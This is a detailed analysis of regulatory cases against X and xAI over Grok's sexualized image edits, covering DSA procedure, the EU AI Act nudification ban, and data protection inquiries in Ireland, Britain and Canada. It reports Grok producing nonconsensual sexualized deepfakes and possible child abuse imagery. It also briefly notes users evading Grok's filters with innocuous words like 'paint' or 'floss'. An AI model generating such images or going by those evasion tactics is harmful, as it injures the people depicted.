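In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures before it finishes investigating. It needs evidence that appears at first sight to show a breach, and a risk of serious damage to the service's users. It could presumably order X to switch off image editing in the EU for a limited, renewable period. The Commission already had this power in January but chose to wait. Ofcom would like a similar power to act urgently without going to court.

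X can also offer commitments. If the Commission accepts them, it makes them binding and ends the case without finding a breach. TikTok settled a dispute over its advertising archive this way in December 2025, promising among other things to update the archive within 24 hours, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. The Commission can reopen a case if the company breaks its commitments. Offering commitments would probably be the cheapest way for SpaceX to end the case, especially if X only had to formalize restrictions it says it already applies.

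If there is no settlement, the Commission must send X preliminary findings, give it access to the file, allow at least 14 days for a reply and consult a board of national regulators. It can then adopt a non-compliance decision, which orders X to end the breach and may include a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission can fine X only if it acted intentionally or negligently. It generally has five years from the end of a breach to impose the fine, and its investigative steps restart that period, so fixing Grok would not protect X from a penalty for what happened in January.

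X must also draw up an action plan to address breaches of the risk duties and pay for an independent audit of the plan. If X does not comply with the decision, the Commission can impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay.

### Whose turnover counts

The DSA ties the maximum fine to the turnover of "the provider" of the platform. Article 74 does not specify whether that means XIUC, xAI or the whole SpaceX group.

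The Commission seems to regard the provider of X as something larger than the Irish subsidiary, XIUC. In the full version of its January press release, reprinted by IT-Online, the Commission describes Grok as a tool "developed by the provider of X," but xAI develops Grok, not XIUC. This wording is not a legal finding, but it fits the approach of EU competition law, under which the Commission normally counts the turnover of all the companies that form a single business under common control.

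In October 2024, before SpaceX owned X, Commission officials were reportedly discussing whether to treat Musk personally as the provider and count the revenue of his private companies, including SpaceX. To count SpaceX's revenue now, the Commission would only have to argue that a parent company that owns X outright is part of the provider.

The maximum fine, 6% of annual revenue, would be $192 million based on the AI segment's 2025 revenue, or about $1.1 billion based on the whole SpaceX group's. The limit depends on revenue in the financial year before the decision, so a decision in 2027 would use the figures for 2026. The AI segment's revenue was more than $10 billion in the second and third quarters of 2026, so the maximum fine would exceed $600 million even if only that segment counted. Daily penalties could reach roughly $440,000 based on the AI segment's 2025 revenue, or $2.6 million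 based on the group's.

These are maximums. The Commission must take into account how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and whether the company had done it before.

### A court order as the last resort

The DSA allows access to a platform to be restricted temporarily, but only as a last resort. Under Article 82, the Commission must first have exhausted its other powers to stop the breach. The breach must also persist and cause serious harm that no other power under EU or national law could prevent. The Commission must then allow at least 14 working days for comments before it can ask the regulator in the company's home country to act.

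For X, that regulator is Coimisiún na Meán. It would first require XIUC's management to examine the situation and adopt a plan to end the breach. It could go to court only if XIUC did not do enough, the serious harm continued, and the breach entailed "a criminal offence involving a threat to the life or safety of persons." According to legalblog.ie's *Digital Services Enforcement*, Irish law lets the regulator ask the High Court to order an internet provider to block a service.

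A restriction lasts four weeks. The court can let the regulator extend it by four weeks at a time, up to a maximum number of extensions. Before each extension, the regulator has to conclude that X has still not taken the necessary steps and that the restriction does not unduly cut people off from lawful information. It must consider how many people are affected and whether they have a good alternative, which would be a serious obstacle to extending a restriction on a network as large as X.

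Articles 51 and 82 also do not specify how an order from an Irish court would bind internet providers in the other 26 member states, so a block might at first work only in Ireland.

Some of Grok's images could meet the condition about criminal offenses. The DSA's duty to report suspected crimes uses almost the same words, and a recital gives child sexual abuse as an example. EU law on child sexual abuse material covers realistic generated images, but generally only if they show sexually explicit conduct or a child's sexual organs. Many of the pictures in CCDH's estimate of 23,000, which included children in swimwear, would probably not qualify. Fake nudes of adults harm the people in them, but X's lawyers could dispute whether they threaten anyone's life or safety.

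The other conditions are much further from being met. The Commission has not announced preliminary findings, so it is far from exhausting its powers. Before a block, X would have to lose the case, ignore the decision, keep paying daily penalties and then reject a final demand from the Irish regulator. X could end the process at almost any point by disabling Grok's image editing in the EU, so a block would require more defiance than X has shown in Europe.

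The EU is less likely than Britain to block X over Grok. Both the DSA and Britain's Online Safety Act require a continuing breach, but Ofcom can in principle ask for an urgent order before finishing its investigation, and the Commission cannot. Under the DSA, SpaceX is more likely to have to remove a feature than to lose access to the EU market.

### How X's first DSA case has gone

X has already been through most of this procedure over other issues. In the case that began in December 2023, the Commission issued preliminary findings in July 2024 and a non-compliance decision on 5 December 2025. It fined X €120 million, the first penalty under the DSA.

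The Commission found that X's blue checkmarks deceived users about who was behind an account, that its archive of advertisements was inadequate, and that it denied researchers proper access to public data. It fined X about $137 million, less than 1% of SpaceX's revenue in 2025. The Commission left the parts of the case about illegal content and recommendations for later, and has not announced a decision on them almost three years after opening the proceedings.

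X challenged the decision in court but also worked to comply with it. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's action plan on advertising and research data. X promised a faster advertising archive with better search, free data for eligible researchers, and terms that no longer forbid those researchers to collect public posts automatically, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reported the agreement on 15 July, so X has until about mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan. An external auditor will then check the results.

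The plan could make Grok easier to monitor, though it does not cover Grok itself. Outside researchers produced nearly all the public counts of Grok's images by collecting posts from X. If X keeps its promises, the next such study should be easier and carry less legal risk.

The national regulators' board told the Commission on 15 June that the proposed changes were only partly adequate and that the audit arrangements, and therefore the plan as a whole, were insufficient. The Commission accepted the plan anyway and added several clarifications that X has to consider. If it had rejected the plan, it could have imposed daily penalties and, once those were exhausted, moved toward restricting access. It preferred to keep X cooperating, even on terms that most of the national regulators considered too weak, and it might treat promises about Grok the same way.

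If the Grok case moved at the same speed as the earlier case, the Commission would reach a decision in about January 2028 and accept an action plan that summer. It is already a little behind, since the earlier case produced preliminary findings in less than seven months. But there is no fixed timetable, and an offer from X could end the case much sooner.

### The US government joins the lawsuit

X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the €120 million decision. The court can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. On 24 September 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it had applied to support X's side (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). In July the department had also sought to intervene for xAI in an American lawsuit over gas turbines at a data center.

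Brett Shumate, who leads the department's civil division, accused the Commission of trying to regulate American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction." That is a weak description of X, because an Irish company provides the network to millions of Europeans. The argument makes more sense if Shumate meant American parent companies. If the court limited how far the Commission can hold a parent responsible for X, SpaceX would have a better argument for excluding its rocket and satellite revenue from the calculation of any later fine over Grok.

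Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, replied that the EU has a "sovereign right" to pass laws that protect its citizens and that the Commission had plenty of evidence. He did not expect the case to affect tariff talks with Washington.

### A decisive test, or censorship

Vergnolle argues that the Grok case will show whether the DSA works at all. The case involves sexual images of children, which are more clearly illegal than almost anything else online. Vergnolle asks how the Commission will deal with disinformation or addictive design, where people disagree about what the harm is, if it can't secure meaningful consequences here.

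X's own risk reports support this argument. Vergnolle found that they treated the protection of minors mainly as a matter of checking ages and limiting children's access to the platform. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still classed its spread as a "low risk item." The DSA relies on companies to look for such dangers before they cause harm, but X apparently left out the product that caused the harm in this case.

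Vergnolle writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, but that figure is CCDH's estimate, not a minimum, and many of the images may not meet the legal definition. If the Commission has to classify individual images, the legal question is less clear-cut than Vergnolle suggests. It may not have to, though, because Articles 34 and 35 concern how X assessed and managed the risk, and a company can breach them by failing to consider what a new image editor might do.

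Ten months without announced findings is not yet a failure by the Commission's usual standards. The DSA sets no deadline for these investigations, and the Commission normally says their length depends on the case's complexity, how far the company cooperates and how it exercises its rights of defense. On 3 December, the day Vergnolle's article appeared, the Commission issued preliminary findings about fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), that case began in April 2024, more than two and a half years earlier.

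But the Commission promised to investigate Grok "as a matter of priority," and speed is especially important here because Grok produced the images so quickly. A fine two years later may deter other companies, but it does not stop images that are spreading now. Interim measures exist for that purpose, but the Commission did not use them in the weeks when they would have mattered most. Vergnolle also doubts that new rules are the best answer when the EU has yet to enforce the existing ones vigorously. The EU has nevertheless added a ban on nudification tools, which took effect in early December.

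American officials object that the DSA is a means of censorship. The Republican-led House Judiciary Committee released the Commission's decision on the €120 million fine and called it a "secret censorship ruling." The DSA requires such decisions to be public, as Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* points out. The State Department's visa bans of December 2025 also covered Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who oversaw the law.

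The description fits the decision against X poorly. The Commission penalized X for misleading checkmarks, a poor advertising archive and restrictions on researchers, none of which concerned what people may say on the platform. The Commission's objection to Grok's sexualized images is also hard to present as an attack on political speech, for the same reasons as in Britain.

The censorship argument is more serious for the recommender system. The systemic risks in Article 34 include effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes," which are far vaguer than the spread of illegal images. A company that faces a fine of 6% of turnover has an incentive to show people less of anything a regulator might dislike, even if it is legal. The Commission took on a question much closer to political speech when it added X's Grok-based recommender to the 2023 case. Its position would be stronger if it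 decided the image case separately.

There is no direct evidence that American pressure has delayed the Grok investigation. The Commission may have accepted X's weak action plan out of caution toward Washington, but it may equally have wanted to get some improvements quickly. Its findings against Meta show that it is still willing to pursue large American platforms.

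## The European ban on nudification tools

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or sexual abuse images of children. The ban is part of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It is aimed at companies that provide AI systems, so it can apply to standalone Grok, which almost certainly has too few European users for the DSA's heaviest duties. It also gives the Commission a more direct way than the DSA to take Grok off the European market.

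### How the ban became law

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act, in November 2025, a month before X introduced its image-editing feature. The proposal did not include the ban. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* traces the ban to the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and to the European Parliament. Each added its own version in March 2026.

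Spain had proposed the ban to the other governments by February. Their written comments, in the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), were mostly favorable. Ireland asked for careful drafting, and Belgium did not want the ban to delay the rest of the package. Slovenia supported Spain but warned against duplicating existing EU law. Finland opposed adding new prohibitions at that stage because companies needed to know well before August which rules would apply to them.

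The European Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March, four days before SpaceX submitted its draft prospectus. Negotiators reached a deal in early May, and the member states' ambassadors confirmed it on 13 May, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June (European Parliament, 2026), and the Council approved it on 29 June.

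The law doesn't name Grok. Its preamble refers only to the "deployment and widespread use" of systems that generate such material. But the timing makes the connection fairly obvious, and The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) mentions the outcry over Grok.

Much of the rest of the package loosens the AI Act. It postpones the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring or policing, from August 2026 to December 2027 or August 2028. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), an analysis by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, concluded that the package weakens the Act and "should never have been put forward".

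### What is banned

The measure bans more than "nudifier" apps, the term used in the announcement of the May deal, which PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reprints. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits companies from putting an AI system on the EU market in either of two situations.

The ban covers systems whose intended purpose is to make the prohibited images, such as an app that only undresses people. It can also cover a general image generator if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without significant technical changes, and if the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent this and to correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

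For adults, the ban covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person engaged in sexually explicit activity, unless that person has explicitly consented. Intimate parts include the genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. The preamble excludes realistic pictures of partly nude people if no intimate parts are visible. Most ordinary bikini edits therefore fall outside the ban, even though they were the most common subject of complaints against Grok in January.

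For children, the ban uses the definition of sexual abuse material in a 2011 EU directive. Consent is irrelevant, and the child does not have to be identifiable or real. This matters for Grok because AI Forensics had recovered sexual imagery of very young-looking people from the standalone service without establishing who they were or whether they were real. However, the definition excludes many pictures of children in swimwear.

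The ban exempts lawful police work and tests of whether a system complies. This exemption depends on each country's criminal law, so a researcher still needs legal advice before testing whether Grok will produce such images.

The ban also covers organizations that use an AI system to make these images. It does not cover private individuals who do so, because the AI Act's definition of a "deployer" excludes personal, non-professional use. A man who uses Grok to digitally undress a colleague in a photo may be committing a crime under national law, but the AI Act's ban applies to xAI rather than to him.

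### Which safeguards are enough

The preamble's examples of safeguards include removing harmful material from training data, training a model to refuse, filtering requests and results, restricting use, detecting abuse and acting on reports. No company has to adopt all of them. The European Parliament and Council wrote that safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited images. Safeguards must also withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them.

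It is unclear how many failures the ban allows. The binding text's "reliably prevent" sounds stricter than the preamble's "sufficiently reduce." A generator that fails once in 100,000 attempts would probably pass, and one that fails half the time would not. The Commission has published draft guidelines that may reduce this uncertainty, but they are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

### Who enforces the ban against Grok

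National authorities enforce the ban against most companies. The Brussels Times reports that 81 members of the European Parliament have complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lack a proper framework for doing so. This does not affect Grok, because the Commission's AI Office is solely responsible for systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and for systems built into very large platforms. Standalone Grok falls into the first group, and Grok inside X falls into both.

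The AI Act applies to xAI even though the company is American. It covers any provider that puts a system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The ban sets no minimum number of users, and it covers a picture even if Grok shows it only to the person who asked for it.

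The AI Office can investigate on its own initiative or after a complaint, and the Commission has set up an online form for complaints. A national authority can also ask the AI Office to look into a case, and the AI Office must say within four months whether it will act. It can demand documents, inspect premises in the EU, and order xAI to give it access to Grok and explain how it works. As under the DSA, xAI could end the case by offering binding commitments, and the AI Office would have to send preliminary findings before imposing a fine.

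The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The AI Act refers to the turnover of the "undertaking," a term from EU competition law. This wording gives the Commission a clearer basis than the DSA does for counting all of SpaceX's revenue. Seven percent of 2025 revenue is $224 million for the AI segment and about $1.3 billion for the whole group.

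SpaceX could try to argue for a lower maximum fine, because a clumsily worded sentence in the new rules puts infringements of "any applicable provision" in a tier with a maximum of 3%. But the same paragraph also refers to the 7% tier, and the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* gives the figure as 7%.

### The power to withdraw Grok

For an investor worried about market access, the fine matters less than the AI Office's power to order a system off the market. This power comes from a 2019 EU regulation that authorities normally use against products such as unsafe toys and electrical goods. It lets them order a company to fix, stop supplying, withdraw or recall a product. Because Grok runs on xAI's own servers, withdrawing it would mean switching it off for people in the EU.

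The AI Office doesn't need a court order for this, but blocking X under the DSA would require one from an Irish court. The AI Office also doesn't seem to need a full non-compliance decision first, because the preamble lists these orders among the general powers it may use directly. It must notify the affected countries' authorities. The 2019 regulation normally gives the company at least ten working days to respond, though an authority can act sooner in urgent cases. xAI could then challenge the order in the EU's courts.

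If xAI ignored such an order, the AI Office could in some circumstances require that access to a website be restricted. The 2019 regulation allows an authority to do this when a product poses a serious risk and nothing else works.

The Commission has the formal power to remove standalone Grok from the EU within weeks, but it would have to choose a proportionate measure. It could order xAI to make Grok refuse certain requests or to disable the editing of photographs of people, which would deal with the problem while leaving the rest of the chatbot available. Complete withdrawal is plausible only if xAI refuses to make such a change or repeatedly fails to make it work.

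Where Grok is built into X, a very large platform, the preamble makes X's risk assessment under the DSA the "first point of entry" for examining it, although the AI Office can still act under the AI Act. Officials enforcing one law may use evidence gathered under the other only if the company agrees, so the Commission may have to ask again for much of what it has collected in the DSA case since January. It must also take any fine in one case into account in the other.

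The Commission has separate powers over the AI models underneath products like Grok. Since 2 August, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of turnover, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Those powers enforce different duties from the nudification ban, so the ban is the more obvious basis for a case about images that digitally undress people.

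### What xAI would have to show

The ban is not retroactive, so the Commission cannot use it to punish what Grok did in January. It probably will cover Grok from December 2026, although xAI might argue that it exempts systems already on the market by then. The AI Act gives some older high-risk systems a grace period, but expressly states that this does not affect the prohibitions.

It would be hard to prove that making nonconsensual images is Grok's intended purpose. Under the AI Act, intended purpose depends on what a provider writes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, and xAI's rules forbid users from undressing real people. xAI markets Spicy mode for racier images, which complicates this a little, but marketing a tool for sexual images does not prove that it is intended for making them without the subject's consent.

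A case would more likely depend on Grok's safeguards. xAI could hardly deny that misuse was foreseeable, because SpaceX itself warned investors about Grok's less restrained modes. The state of the art also weakens xAI's position, because rival chatbots refused the kind of requests that Grok often granted in Reuters' tests in January.

Those results would not prove a breach today, because they are more than ten months old and the reporters did not ask for nudity or sexual acts. The less explicit edit Grok offered the Guardian in October could well be legal under the ban. AI Forensics' findings about standalone Grok in January and the deepfakes Wired found in June are more worrying for xAI. Nobody seems to have published a test, run since 2 December, of whether Grok will produce exactly what the ban prohibits, so whether it complies is an open question.

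To defend itself, xAI would need records showing that Grok refuses to produce nude or sexually explicit images of identifiable people in the app, on the website and inside X. Grok would also have to refuse when users try simple workarounds, such as inventing a scenario or splitting a request into several steps. A paywall would help the defense somewhat, since the preamble mentions restrictions on use, but a paying subscriber can still misuse the product.

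xAI would also have to show that it corrects failures when it learns of them. The removal of the deepfakes after Wired's questions suggests that xAI can respond to a report, but not that it looks for problems itself. Vergnolle cites internal documents according to which Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. If xAI has not enlarged it considerably since, that would be difficult to defend for a service with tens of millions of users.

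xAI does not appear to have commented on the ban. The nearest thing is X's November statement about refusing explicit images, which fits the European rule much better than its broader promise in January. If the protections work as described, Grok probably complies.

The Commission has not accused Grok of breaking the ban. Its announcement on 2 December did not mention Grok, though Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission "will not hesitate" to hold providers to account if they do too little. On the same day, the Commission used the DSA to question Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, but not X, about nudification apps on their services. Its first concern seems to be how people find specialized apps. Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU after the ban began, according to NewsIreland.EU's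 *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

### Did Europe need another law?

Supporters of the ban argue that earlier rules applied too late to prevent harm. Virkkunen said that removing images after the harm, or being transparent about them, is "not nearly enough." The AI Act had previously dealt with deepfakes mainly by requiring labels, but a label does not help someone whose colleagues have seen a fake nude of her. During the negotiations, Belgium also asked for protection that applies before the harm occurs.

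However, Vergnolle questioned adding rules before enforcing the DSA vigorously. A new prohibition will not help much if the same institution takes years to apply it. Slovenia's warning about duplication also has some merit, since one picture that Grok posts on X can now fall under the DSA, the AI Act, data protection law and national criminal law.

This objection is convincing for Grok inside X. The DSA is better there in one respect, because it lets the Commission consider the mass production of bikini edits, which the new ban doesn't cover. The objection is much less convincing for standalone Grok. Before December, the Commission could reach the app and website under the DSA only through the untested "related systems" argument, which xAI would surely contest. Data protection authorities could already investigate xAI, but they have to determine whether it handled personal data lawfully,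 while the ban lets the AI Office examine directly whether Grok will digitally undress people.

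## Data protection investigations in Ireland, Britain and Canada

Data protection law covers fake nudes and also bikini edits, which the EU's nudification ban does not cover. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the version Britain has kept, a regulator only has to show that a company used an identifiable person's picture without a proper legal basis or adequate safeguards.

Regulators in Ireland, Britain and Canada opened cases over Grok's images in January and February 2026. Only the Canadian regulator, which unlike the other two cannot issue orders or fines, had announced findings by early December.

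### Why an edited photograph is personal data

Personal data is any information about an identifiable living person, including a recognizable photograph. Storing, altering or publishing the photograph counts as processing. The company that decides why and how to process the data, called the controller, needs one of six legal grounds, such as the person's consent or a legitimate interest that the person's rights do not outweigh. Someone who posts a vacation photo has not consented to a stranger making a sexualized version of it.

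The edited picture is less obviously personal data, since the body in it may be invented. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada reasoned in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) that a deepfake appears to be about a particular person, so it is that person's information even if what it shows is false. Canada's privacy law differs from the GDPR, but the same conclusion should hold in Europe, where people have a right to correct inaccurate data about themselves. Neither law covers pictures of people who do not exist, so an unknown share of the millions of images that Grok posted is irrelevant to these cases.

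X and xAI told the Canadian regulator that the user who writes the prompt is responsible for collecting and using the information, and does so for "personal" or "artistic" purposes that the law exempts. The Commissioner rejected this because the companies built the tool, host it, collect what users put into it and run it as a business.

The GDPR also exempts purely personal activities, but according to its preamble it still applies to companies that provide the means for them. The EU's Court of Justice made X's position harder to defend in December 2025, three weeks before X introduced its image-editing button. In the *Russmedia* case, someone had posted a fake advertisement that used a woman's photographs and presented her as selling sex. The court held that the website was a controller of the data in the advertisement and should have checked before publication that the advertiser was the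 woman or had her consent. Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling extends to social networks.

### The Irish inquiry

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) notified XIUC of its inquiry on 16 February and announced it the next day. This is the inquiry that SpaceX named in its warning to investors. The Data Protection Commission (2026) is examining the "apparent creation, and publication on the X platform" of intimate or sexualized images of Europeans, including children. It listed four articles of the GDPR:

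- Article 5 contains the basic principles, including that processing must be lawful, fair and transparent.
- Article 6 requires a legal ground for the processing.
- Article 25 requires companies to build safeguards into a product from the start ("data protection by design").
- Article 35 requires a written impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk.

Evidence from Canada is already relevant to the last of these. X's American operator, X Corp., had assessed the image model that Grok adopted in December 2024. The more capable Grok Imagine replaced that model in July 2025, but X Corp. did not update the assessment until March 2026, after the scandal. xAI's own assessment did not separately cover Grok's public account on X, and it rated the periodic generation of sexualized deepfakes a "low" risk. XIUC may have kept better records for Europe, but if it relied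 on these assessments, it will have trouble defending them.

The DPC is the lead regulator for the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway because XIUC is based in Dublin. It must send a draft decision to the other countries' regulators, who have four weeks to object. A board of all the regulators settles any remaining dispute. This process slows a case, but XIUC would have to apply the final decision in all 30 countries.

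The inquiry does not cover xAI, and its scope within X is a little uncertain. The DPC's page refers to Grok's functions "within the X platform." Malta's regulator, the IDPC, published a copy of the announcement, *Irish Data Protection Commission opens investigation into X* (2026), with the narrower phrase "via the @Grok account within the X platform," which might exclude private chats with Grok on X.

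The distinction between X and standalone Grok is also unclear. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, the "Edit Image" button on X sent users to xAI's website, where Grok made the edit. Users could then download the result or post it on X. XIUC could therefore argue that another company did the editing, although the button was on its own platform.

If xAI has no main base of its own in the EU, it has no lead regulator there, and each national authority can act against standalone Grok in its own country. Italy's authority has used this power against other companies. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for about four weeks. In October 2025 the authority issued a similar order against Clothoff, an app that makes fake nude images from photographs of people.

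The DPC has not announced any findings about Grok's images. Its large inquiries usually take years; the one into TikTok's data transfers to China ran from September 2021 to May 2025.

### What the DPC could order

The DPC can reprimand XIUC, order it to change how Grok works, or temporarily or permanently ban some of its processing of personal data. A ban could cover sexualized edits of real people, or all editing of photographs that show people. X would stay online and Grok would still answer questions, but that kind of editing would be unavailable across the EU.

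The DPC can impose a restriction in far fewer steps than the Digital Services Act requires, because it does not have to ask a court for a block or wait for XIUC to defy an earlier decision. A ban must still be proportionate, and a narrow one would be easier to justify now that X says it already refuses such edits.

XIUC could delay or overturn a ban by challenging it in court. When the DPC fined TikTok €530 million in 2025, it also ordered the company to suspend its data transfers to China unless they complied with EU law. By June 2026 the regulator was reconsidering the suspension order because of a court ruling, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026).

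### The 4% fine and SpaceX's revenue

For severe violations, including those of Articles 5 and 6, the maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of a company's total annual revenue (Fortune (2025)), whichever is higher. The maximum for Articles 25 and 35 is half that, so the DPC could impose a much larger fine if it proved that the images were unlawful than if it proved only that XIUC had failed to assess the risk.

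The percentage applies to the worldwide revenue of the "undertaking," a competition-law term that the AI Act also uses. In February 2025, in a case about the Danish furniture chain ILVA, the Court of Justice confirmed that an undertaking under the GDPR can be a whole corporate group. Four percent of 2025 revenue is about $750 million for SpaceX and $128 million for its AI segment.

SpaceX has one good counterargument, because it bought X in February 2026, after the worst of the episode. In a 2014 competition case about the zipper maker YKK, the same court held that the cap on a fine for an infringement before a takeover depends on the acquired company's own revenue. If that reasoning carries over to the GDPR, SpaceX's rocket and satellite revenue would not count toward the cap for what happened in January. The argument would not help with a breach that continued after the purchase, and the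 DPC could reply that Musk controlled both companies all along.

### How Ireland stopped Grok's training in 2024

The DPC can act much faster than it does in its inquiries. In May 2024 X began using Europeans' public posts to train Grok. Users could not opt out until 16 July, more than two months later, and the setting did not reach everyone at once, according to CPO Magazine.

In August the DPC asked the Irish High Court to suspend the processing, using a power for urgent cases that it had never used. Within days, before the court ruled, X agreed to stop (DLA Piper, *Ireland*). In September X made the commitment permanent and the case ended.

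X's undertaking covered only posts that it had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, describes it more broadly, as a promise never to train Grok on EU users' data and to delete what X had already used. The undertaking did not rule out a new dispute, and in April 2025 the Data Protection Commission (2025) opened a separate inquiry into the training of Grok on Europeans' public posts.

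The DPC intervened again in November 2026, this time without a court case. X had been training AI models on information that its AI agent, Grok Bot, gathered about other people while working for users. The DPC called this a serious concern and asked X to stop, and X confirmed that it had, according to a Politico report summarized in EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*. On 4 December the DPC announced that several companies, which it did not name, had dropped plans to train AI on private messages. *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model* (2026) describes such training as incompatible with the GDPR.

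X has quickly given in to DPC pressure at least twice. Both disputes were about training, though, and Europeans could use Grok throughout. X would have more to lose from an order to switch off image editing, so it would have more reason to fight one.

There is also no public sign that the DPC considered asking the High Court for an emergency order in early January 2026, when one would have been easiest to justify.

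### The British investigations of X and xAI

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2026), opened formal investigations of XIUC and xAI on 3 February, having first contacted the companies on 7 January. Ofcom explained the same day that it could not pursue xAI over illegal images made by standalone Grok.

Unlike Ofcom, the ICO can examine an edit that the standalone app shows to only one person. It can also pursue xAI, an American company, because xAI offers Grok to people in Britain.

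The ICO is examining whether the companies used people's data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they built adequate safeguards into Grok. The investigation covers video and still images. The ICO plans to study the companies' legal grounds and technical choices, which should show whether xAI tried to prevent such edits before December or only reacted to the outcry.

If the ICO finds a breach, it can issue an enforcement notice, which may ban some or all processing of personal data. This makes it the British regulator with the most direct power over standalone Grok, at least until ministers extend the Online Safety Act to chatbots. A company that appeals normally does not have to comply until a tribunal rules, but in urgent cases the ICO can demand compliance within as little as 24 hours.

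The ICO can also fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Its guidance on fines follows the European approach of counting the whole group's revenue, so SpaceX could face roughly the same maximum in Britain as in Ireland, on top of any Irish fine.

In February the ICO had not decided whether there was enough evidence of a breach. The investigation was still open on 8 October, according to *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026). That day the ICO announced that ten large AI developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had changed or promised to change how they handle personal data. xAI had been the eleventh company in the program, but the ICO paused its supervision of xAI when it opened the formal investigation.

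xAI's absence from the list therefore does not mean that it refused to cooperate. It does mean that xAI has no agreed set of improvements to point to, while its main competitors do. In the same announcement, the ICO promised to intervene where organizations "expose people to avoidable harm," as Poireault (2026), in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*, reported.

### What Canada found

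Canada's Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, opened a case against X Corp. and xAI on 15 January and published his findings on 11 June. He concluded that both companies had broken PIPEDA, the federal privacy law for businesses, in two ways.

The companies had used people's information to make sexualized deepfakes without valid consent. Dufresne held that they needed express consent from the people shown, because such pictures are sensitive, unexpected and potentially very harmful. Both companies acknowledged that they had no process for obtaining it.

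The companies had also used the information for a purpose that a reasonable person would consider inappropriate. Dufresne accepted that offering an image editor is a legitimate business, but not if the editor can produce nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes of real people. He agreed that checking everyone's consent might be impractical on a service like X, but he thought this made effective filters more necessary, since the companies had created the difficulty by releasing the tool.

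The companies blamed "adversarial users" who got around Grok's safeguards with innocent-looking words such as "paint" or "floss." They said they started their crisis procedure on 28 December, but they did not introduce the main technical restrictions until 8 January. Dufresne called this response insufficient and too slow.

The companies say that on 8 January xAI blocked Grok's public account from making sexualized deepfakes of identifiable people, and that on 14 January it extended the block to private chats and standalone Grok. The earlier date helps explain why sexualized images on X had become much rarer before X announced its restrictions. The claim about the second block is harder to fully believe, because Reuters reporters were still getting sexualized edits of themselves from Grok at the end of the month.

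X Corp. also told Dufresne that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. It did not make the starting total clear, and half of several million would still be a large number. xAI gave no figures on how well its safeguards worked in standalone Grok.

### What xAI accepted and what it refused

Dufresne recommended that the companies immediately suspend Grok Imagine on all their products until they could show him that their safeguards were sufficient. They refused, saying a suspension was unwarranted because of their newer measures, which included better detection of requests to remove clothing and of images of minors. The companies also cited the paywall on standalone Grok's Imagine feature, though nonpaying users could still make a limited number of images in its chat section.

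The companies disputed the findings but accepted the other recommendations:

- a formal process for anticipating privacy problems in new products, within six months
- annual audits of Grok's safeguards by an independent third party, until the problem is fully resolved
- evidence within six months that they regularly look for sexualized deepfakes without waiting for an incident
- a progress report within three months on clearer warnings to users and better assessments before release

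They also promised quarterly reports with statistics. If they keep these promises, Dufresne will have better evidence than any outside researcher has had of whether Grok's filters work, especially for the standalone service. The six-month deadlines fall around mid-December 2026.

The companies rejected only the recommendation to suspend a product, the only one that would have taken a product away from users. X had about 8.8 million daily users in Canada in April 2025, and xAI reported about 1.3 million there in February 2026. Dufresne could not impose a suspension because current law gives him no power to issue orders, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026). He has asked Parliament for the power to issue orders and impose fines.

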